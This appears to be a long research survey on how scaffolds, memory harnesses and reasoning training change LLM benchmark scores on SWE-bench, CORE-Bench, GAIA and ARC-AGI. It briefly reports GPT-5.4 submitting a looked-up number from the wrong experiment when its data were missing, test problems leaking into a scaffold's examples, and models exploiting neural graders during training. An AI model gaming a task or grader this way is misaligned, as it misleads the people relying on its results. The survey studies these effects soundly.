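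It is hard to add or remove a scaffold while holding everything else fixed. A new scaffold usually brings new tools and instructions, and it may use far more tokens. The computer's resource limits also matter, since Anthropic found that coding agents could solve problems under generous limits that they couldn't solve under tight ones.

### Measuring an addition in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain that Aschenbrenner later used. The calculation has four steps:

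1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the addition.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an addition beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain from the addition.

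One of their cases is Toolformer, a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates, so the gain on those tests was at least the ratio of the two, or about 20. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1 percent of the pretraining. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with 7 times its training compute. It didn't improve significantly on translation, even though it had a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

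Epoch AI's summary under the same title reports that some additions were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1 percent of the cost. That cost excludes the extra computation each time someone uses the system. A scaffold called LATS, which searches through many possible actions, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, a gain worth more than 10 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

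The gain depends on the task. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more pretraining helps with almost everything, so a gain of 20 on math problems doesn't make a model equal to one trained with 20 times the compute. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do the task at all without the addition. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for scaffolds that let a model play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, although such cases matter most for whether a scaffold can supply a missing ability.

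These figures are dated because they come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, before developers trained models to reason at length. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from chain of thought when they repeated the calculation with newer models and other datasets.

### Coding scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, their scaffolds for programming, and each has tuned its scaffold to its own models. METR (2026) tested whether these products beat the plainer scaffolds it uses to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

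METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the best one. METR then repeatedly resampled the results to see how much of any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant.

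METR also looked for reasons why the commercial scaffolds might have underperformed. It raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. A more plausible reason is that both products are designed for a person to check in, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference, but it makes it unlikely that METR's published horizons are far too low because of its choice of scaffold.

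Scaffolds made more difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems checked by human reviewers. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. These are maximums, so a typical switch would matter less, and Epoch gives no error ranges for them. Epoch says the effect is especially large for weaker models. It considers a standard minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent good enough for comparing models, but recommends products like Claude Code for finding out the most a model can do.

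Models can now score well with a minimal scaffold. SWE-bench's developers run models with only a command line, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists GPT-5 Mini at 59.9 percent in that setup. The much more elaborate Devin scored far lower on the original SWE-bench in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ. It may also favor the newer model, because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems in training.

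Epoch's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold. But it changed the test environments and token limits at the same time, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

### Research and general tasks

Researchers at Princeton run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models on many benchmarks with shared software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers compared a general scaffold with one designed for the task. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. It also usually cost more.

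The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. However, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that each HAL benchmark includes only two scaffolds, a small sample of what engineers could build.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed HAL data on 18 models. After allowing for cost and for differences between benchmarks, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. They also used HAL's general scaffold as the baseline, and a worse baseline would have made every other scaffold look better.

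In a later, clearer experiment, described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected CORE-Bench Hard and ran three models, each with three scaffolds, on its 39 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. OpenCode is an open-source coding scaffold, and CORE-Agent is the scaffold that came with the benchmark.

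| Model | Its developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 (83–99), Codex | 84.6 (70–93) | 51.3 (36–66) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 (76–96), Claude Code | 82.1 (67–91) | 82.1 (67–91) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 (80–97), Claude Code | 82.1 (67–91) | 100 (91–100) |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Some runs used different reasoning settings, but that can't explain GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between Codex and CORE-Agent, because it had the same setting in both.

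Two differences in the logs may explain the gap between the scaffolds. GPT-5.4 read its answer off a picture of a chart in 56 percent of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1 percent in Codex. When agents hit an error, they chose to find and fix its cause 49 percent of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 82 percent in Codex. Across all the scaffolds, these direct fixes succeeded 95 percent of the time, while rewriting the original code from scratch succeeded 68 percent of the time.

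In one task, the CORE-Agent scaffold left GPT-5.4 with an empty data folder because the links to the data were broken. The model searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them and got the right answer. In Codex, GPT-5.4 traced a crash in the same task to an overlong file path, changed one setting and finished. GPT-5.4 could evidently diagnose a fault, but it didn't do so in CORE-Agent.

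More expensive scaffolds aren't reliably better. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) lists GPT-5.4's scores on CocoaBench, another agent test, as 45.1 percent in Codex at $0.70 a task, 45.1 percent in the open-source OpenClaw at $1.00, and 36.6 percent in Cocoa Agent at $2.30.

### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to Chollet's original puzzles. Each puzzle includes example pairs of colored grids: an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. Before submitting an answer, a scaffold can test a proposed rule on these examples and rule it out if it gives a wrong output.

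Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the resulting method a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025*. In a typical version, the model proposes many rules or programs, the scaffold tests them on the examples, and the model uses the errors to revise them. The cycle repeats until a program fits all the examples.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a loop of this general kind from the company Poetiq. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent by itself, at $0.81 a task, and 54 percent inside the loop, at $31 a task. The loop added 23 points and made each task about 38 times as expensive. Poetiq reported a similar score for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task.

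Newer models soon passed that score without an outside loop. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8 percent and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6 percent as of February 2026. Deep Think cost $13.62 a task, less than half as much as Poetiq's loop with Gemini 3 Pro.

These results don't show that refining answers became unnecessary, since the refinement loop may have moved from Poetiq's code into Google's product or into the model's training. Deep Think, a mode in which the system reasons for much longer, used 138,000 reasoning tokens on one of the original ARC puzzles, which Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens. Chollet and colleagues see long chains of thought as a form of refinement, because the model proposes a rule, checks it and tries another if it fails. They also expected companies to build general refinement loops into their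 own systems, where outsiders can't see them.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Many engineers expect elaborate scaffolds to lose their value as models improve. The ARC scores fit that expectation but don't test it directly, because even if a new model alone beats an old model in a loop, the new model might do better still in the same loop. The direct test is to put stronger and weaker models in the same scaffolds and see whether the stronger models gain less.

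Even then, percentages can mislead. If a scaffold doubles the odds of success, a model that solves 50 percent of the tasks rises to 67 percent, while a model that starts at 95 percent rises to only 97.4 percent. The scaffold looks almost useless for the better model, even though it doubled the odds for both, because that model had little room to improve. Gundlach and colleagues convert scores to log-odds for this reason.

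Starace (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and registered the predictions before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Starace ran five models three times per question in each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model played a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews the work. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out.

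Starace predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus scored 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater scaffold but 56 percent with ReAct, and Starace rejected the prediction.

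That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The figures leave out attempts that a software fault interrupted, and if those attempts count as failures, the 28-point gap falls to 14. More importantly, ReAct had a browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked their text editor. The gap for Opus may come from the tools as much as from the planning and rating, since Opus did about equally well in the two scaffolds that shared tools.

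The comparisons with identical tools are inconclusive too. Haiku did much worse on the easier questions when it had to plan first, which suggests that a bad plan can hurt a weak model's performance. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment, scored 86 percent on the harder questions when it planned first and 75 percent with the planner, actor and rater, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a separate planning step may help less when a model can already plan in its chain of thought.

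Other evidence is mixed. Epoch's observation about weaker models and METR's finding that plain ReAct matched Claude Code both support the expectation. But Davidson and colleagues noted that chain of thought usually helped larger models more, and GPT-5.4's 44-point gap shows that a strong recent model can still depend heavily on its scaffold. The gap doesn't show that the model needed an elaborate scaffold, since METR describes Codex, where GPT-5.4 did well, as a simple loop with a good file editor.

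The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a strong model often needs only a simple scaffold, provided the scaffold suits the model. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but acknowledge that they don't have enough data over time to measure a trend.

### Why a gain doesn't reveal its source

A higher score shows that an addition helped, but not whether it released an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench are good evidence of release. GPT-5.4 solved each of the 39 tasks in at least one scaffold, so its failures in CORE-Agent don't show that it lacked the ability. Luck explains part of this result, since a model that gets several tries will solve some tasks it can't solve reliably.

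At the other extreme, a scaffold's builder can supply the answers. Kapoor and colleagues tested a scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark that gave the model worked examples. From the scores alone, they could have concluded that the scaffold was good, but when they read the logs, they found that the examples included actual problems from the test, and they threw out the results.

Training can also make the comparison harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together. If a model trained this way does worse in another scaffold, the new scaffold may lack a part the model needs, or the model may be unfamiliar with it.

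Poetiq's loop is harder to classify because the jump from 31 to 54 percent fits two explanations. Gemini 3 Pro may often have produced the right rule in its first few guesses, and the loop mostly selected it. Or the model may have found the right rule only after the scaffold showed it where earlier guesses had failed. An experimenter could distinguish these by saving the first round of guesses and counting how often it included the correct rule.

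## The same models under different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's puzzles now have an interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. Several groups have run the same models on its games with different scaffolds, the code around a model, and the scores vary widely. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent in one scaffold and 99.9 percent in another. Some of these gaps appear because a scaffold restores something the test had taken away from the model, and others because people worked out how to play such games and built their method into the scaffold.

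### Games without instructions

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player presses one of a few keys, clicks a cell or undoes a move, and the board changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to discover that the goal is to reproduce a picture in the corner by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

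Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one.

A level's score compares the AI's actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, the level scores (20/40)² = 25 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. The cap of 115 percent keeps a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's equation puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132 percent, but the text gives 115 percent.) Each level's weight is proportional to its number, so an AI that finishes only the first three of six levels gets at most 6/21 of the credit, or 29 percent. No game can score more than 100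 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour, or simulate the game thousands of times, without lowering its score. The scoring therefore favors scaffolds that let a model test its ideas outside the game.

### The official rules and the launch tests

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to measure the model, not the people who prepared it. It tests models on 55 games that it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the model companies' servers. Every model gets the same short prompt, no tools, and no scaffold made for these games. Another 55 games stay fully private for a competition. The 25 public games don't count. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

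Rules about scaffolds can't prevent a company from training a model on imitations of the games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numerical color code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score at launch, 0.50 percent. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build scaffolds with three of the public games in mind, and then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a scaffold and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 percent with and without the Duke scaffold.

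ARC Prize concluded that the format of the board doesn't prevent models from playing, since Opus won at TR87 through the same interface. That is sound, at least for TR87. ARC Prize also concluded that hand-built scaffolds are a poor measure of progress, because their success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen games. That doesn't follow from this pair of games, because TR87 isn't among the three games ARC Prize lists as the builders' targets. If the builders hadn't seen TR87, their scaffold worked on one new game and failed on another.

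The scaffold's contribution is also unclear. ARC Prize credits a "handcrafted strategy", which would make TR87 a case of human design. But the Duke scaffold's main feature let the model write Python code to look up its own past moves, which is closer to a better memory.

### Giving back the model's earlier reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the official harness handicapped its models by discarding their private reasoning after every action. A model could read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

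OpenAI changed both settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and replacing truncation with compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. With these changes, Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

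OpenAI tested its own model on public games, so the figures warrant some caution. It also reports only the combined gain from the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown. But neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. Human testers also remember why they made their last move. The gain therefore seems to come from removing a handicap, although Sol still scored below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on these games.

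According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. Another point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style programming interface that lacked some features.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize enables no extra tools, such as code execution, unless it declares them.

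ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
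| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter added between 36 and 81 points, and its most expensive run cost less than the cheapest run in the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences among the adapter's scores mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain large gains in all six rows.

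With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. If Astra did little hidden reasoning with effort set to none, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history.

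The Next Web also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the same minimal scaffold, so the fair comparison shows a gain of about 55 points.

Astra's two scores are the clearest example of a score rising because a handicap was removed. The games weren't public, the adapter contains no advice about them, and any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize still has a reason to report the Standard score, because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. On that view, part of the gap between the scores comes from a real weakness in Astra's note-taking.

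The results also refuted ARC Prize's guess before launch that humans would continue to use fewer actions than AI. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish a game would need much more exploration. But in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now says that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. The guess still holds for brute-force methods. Humans were still much cheaper, at roughly $13 per tester before bonuses, compared with about $340 a game for the 99.9 percent run.

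### A complete log and code to search it

The adapter relies on compaction, which discards detail. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything instead. It starts with ordinary coding agents, which already have files, a command line and Python. After each move, the scaffold logs the level, the model's plan, the action and the entire resulting board. The model can search this log for text or write Python to analyze it. The prompt is only about 30 lines long.

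On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points for the three models they compared, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The average gain was 18.0. They then removed parts of the system, using GPT-5.5:

| Change to the system | Score with the log | Score without the log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Erase the model's other files after every call | 40.7% | 19.9% |
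| Compact the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000 | 44.3% | Lower, no figure given |
| Remove the tools for writing and editing files | 38.3% | Not reported |
| Remove Python as well | 27.2% | Not reported |
| Remove text search as well, leaving only file reading | 23.1% | Not reported |

The log brought no visible benefit when the agent could only read files. The agent scored 23.1 percent that way, compared with 24.0 percent with all its tools but no log. Most of the gain came when the model could write programs to examine its history, and it had to supply that programming skill itself. The log also made the model's own notes nearly unnecessary and let it work with a much smaller context. The agent did worse when the log kept only the last 25 actions.

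The log helped most when the current board didn't reveal the rules. In a maze game where the player controls two blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. When the board showed nearly everything, scores were high with or without the log.

Fox and colleagues also tested the log on NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row and could consult its log of the earlier ones. Its best score in each five-game series averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent without the log. This makes it less likely that the log helps only on ARC's games.

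PRO-LONG therefore mostly removes a handicap too. Its builders made some choices, such as recording whole boards and encouraging the model to search them with code, but the log contains no advice about how to play. Scores vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2 percent, but scored 60.1 percent when counting only the best of five runs on each game.

### Notation and tools that Astra wrote for itself

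Astra also built some of its own scaffolding. In its notes for the games, it invented a compact shorthand for objects, positions and plans. One line listed the length that each of two colored mechanisms should have after each step in a sequence of changes. Another matched controls to their coordinates on the board. ARC Prize had seen similar behavior in other models but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation and written its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

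ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code, and Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and one for the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against the board. PRO-LONG doesn't require the model to build simulators like these.

This partly answers Kannegieter's doubt about judgment, since Astra itself chose the tools for each game. But combining a simulator with a search is a standard way to solve puzzle games in code, so Astra may have been applying a familiar design. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

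### Scaffolds with a method built in

Other scaffolds give the model a method for solving the games. WorldModeler, which Fox and colleagues compare with their own scaffold, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to write a simulator of the game and keep correcting it. *Schema* (2026) describes a scaffold with custom tools for predicting the next board, checking predictions against past moves and searching for a plan. In four configurations, this scaffold raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2 percent in the basic harness to 86.1–99.2 percent.

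*Schema* concludes that frontier models don't lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. That may be right, but its ablation suggests that the models needed help with planning. On one game level, a version without the planning tool had a simulator that passed all 252 checks, but the agent worked out its routes by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full scaffold. The benefit of adding a search program to an already correct model of the game resembles LeCun's distinction between modeling the world and planning. Code also mattered, since a version that described the game in prose scored lower, at 58.8.

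*Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.9 percent on the public games in a scaffold that builds explicit models of the games, compared with 40.7 percent in the Standard harness. In the new scaffold, it scored at least 97.6 percent on every game, including BP35, which Opus 4.6 had failed with and without a scaffold. But the new scaffold could run code, unlike the Standard harness. Also, in 22 of the 25 games, the wins that counted came after sessions in the same run that didn't count.

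All these scaffolds include human design, because someone decided in advance that the model should build a simulator or an explicit set of rules. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that strong models now finish nearly all the public games in several different scaffolds, so finishing them doesn't show how much a world-model design adds.

It is also uncertain how well public scores predict results on the other games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private games. That is about 10 points lower than its score on the public games, which fits the paper better than the policy.

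### Is perception the bottleneck?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that models fail at these games mainly because they can't make sense of the board. A model that receives the board as text has to reconstruct shapes and distances from 4,096 numbers or symbols. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a maze game in several forms. With numbers alone, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture, it solved the level in 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the objects as well, it took 12. When it could also write Python, it took 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

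Banwait's scaffold, Sarbloh, prepares such descriptions automatically. Its code finds the objects and calculates which ones the player can reach and which have matching shapes. It then outputs a guess about what each object is for, along with a one-action test of that guess. On two opening boards, this briefing scored 25 of 28 points on a checklist for understanding the scene, while a plain text listing scored 3.

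The evidence for the general claim is thin. The Gemini comparison was a single trial. The checklist covered the two boards used to develop the briefing, and the grader knew which version was which. On 23 other games, the scaffold always reconstructed the board correctly, but its guesses about objects and their effects were right only 6 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the kind of guess. In the most direct comparison, one run on the public games scored 59.4 percent without the briefing and another scored 63.5 percent with it, a small gain from fixing the supposed main bottleneck.

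Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, compared with 1.21 for an earlier winner, but the two used different models. The submission that introduced the full briefing also changed how the system stored and discarded information, so we can't attribute its gain to perception alone.

Banwait counts any wrong belief about what an object is or does as an error of perception, so few errors are left to count as failures of reasoning. In ARC Prize's reading of 160 replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most common failure came after perception. The models recognized what an action did but couldn't turn it into a rule for the game. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key turned the bucket and by step 6 that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

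Fable 5 also scored 94.6 percent in PRO-LONG, with a limit of 2,000 actions, even though it received every board as text. This suggests that text input is not a great barrier for the strongest models, though it may still hold back weaker ones. Sarbloh's briefing supplies human design, since Banwait included eight roles that objects commonly play in games.

### From scaffolds into models

ARC Prize expects the best general scaffold ideas to end up inside the models. Its example is chain of thought, which outside researchers first used with GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold it as part of o1. If the same happens with memory and planning, scores should rise even in the Standard harness.

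The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 percent in March 2026 to 30.2 percent in July with Opus 5 and 62.7 percent in September with Astra. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists higher scores for newer models in the Standard harness: 65.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The Fable 5.2 score comes from an earlier checkpoint, which was tuned differently from the released model at the effort level tested.

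The Standard harness has no special scaffold for the games, so one can't explain this rise. Better note-taking plausibly explains part of it, given how precise Astra's notes were. But developers may also have trained their models on similar games, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much that contributed.

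## Reasoning training and the System 1 objection

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to use it at length. This training is their main answer to the complaint that neural networks react quickly but don't deliberate. It has made models much better at problems with checkable answers. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the written steps, or how far the improvement extends to work that a program can't grade.

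### Fast and slow thinking

The objection borrows a distinction between two kinds of thinking from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. As *On logic and generative AI* (2024) explains, System 1 is fast and good at spotting patterns, but prone to bias. System 2 is slow and takes effort, and can override System 1. An experienced chess player can beat a beginner with System 1 but needs System 2 against an equal.

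In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) classed the deep learning of the day as System 1 and assigned System 2, with its step-by-step logic and planning, to future deep learning. He especially wanted systems that could recombine familiar concepts in situations unlike their training data, as when someone trapped in a car breaks the window with a headrest. He wrote in the lecture's abstract that attention and progress in reinforcement learning were opening the door to System 2 tasks, so he wasn't rejecting neural networks.

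Bengio proposed building the missing abilities into the network's design. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) presents this bottleneck as one of the biases that may have helped reasoning evolve. According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), he thinks a shared workspace in the brain makes thought sequential. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) adds that people can generally put the concepts they think about consciously into words. A chain of thought is also sequential and verbal, although nobody redesigned the network to produce it.

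LeCun's version of the objection, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* from March 2024, is that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, so the total depends only on the size of the network and the number of tokens in the answer. An easy question and an impossible one get equal computation if their answers are equally long, whereas a person spends more time on a harder problem.

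The architecture fixes the amount of computation per token (approximately, since attention takes more as the text grows), but training can change how many tokens a model writes before answering. A model with 92 layers, one of the sizes LeCun mentions, runs 920 layers to write 10 tokens and 920,000 to write 10,000. Under his premise, then, a model can work harder on a hard question, but only by writing more.

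LeCun also expected systems that could plan their answers to have a very different architecture from models that predict one token after another. His preferred system would hold an abstract representation of the answer, improve it step by step using a score of how well it fits the question, and only then put it into words. He called it "incredibly wasteful" to generate many texts and pick the best one.

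### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of reasoning training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, which they trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The prompt told it to write its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason. They used a method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

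1. Give the model a question and sample a group of attempts. DeepSeek used 16.
2. Check each attempt with a program. A math answer must match the known answer, and code must pass a set of tests. A second reward encourages the required format.
3. Compare each attempt's reward with the group average to get its advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The method limits the size of each change and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

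The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. If three of the four were correct, each would get only about 0.6, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group gives no indication of which attempt was better.

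Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful attempt becomes more probable along with the useful ones. Over many attempts, though, the useful steps should appear in successes more often, and R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

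### What the training changed

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The average human contestant scored well below 77.9 percent.

The model's responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, it stopped partway through the algebra for an equation with nested square roots and went back to the original equation.

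Guo and colleagues emphasize that they never taught the model these strategies or directly rewarded it for using them. But they did influence it somewhat, by requiring written reasoning in the prompt and setting a maximum response length. When they raised that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, accuracy and response length both jumped.

Part of the 62-point gain on AIME may also come from learning the answer format. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, provides a better comparison because it learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning added another 15 points on AIME. The jump o1-preview made on disguised Blocksworld is weaker evidence because the earlier score came from a different model.

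Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training matches the performance older methods reach with $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. That is about one power of ten on Aschenbrenner's scale. Epoch calls the figure rough and says it varies by benchmark. The estimate covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the compute later used to generate longer answers.

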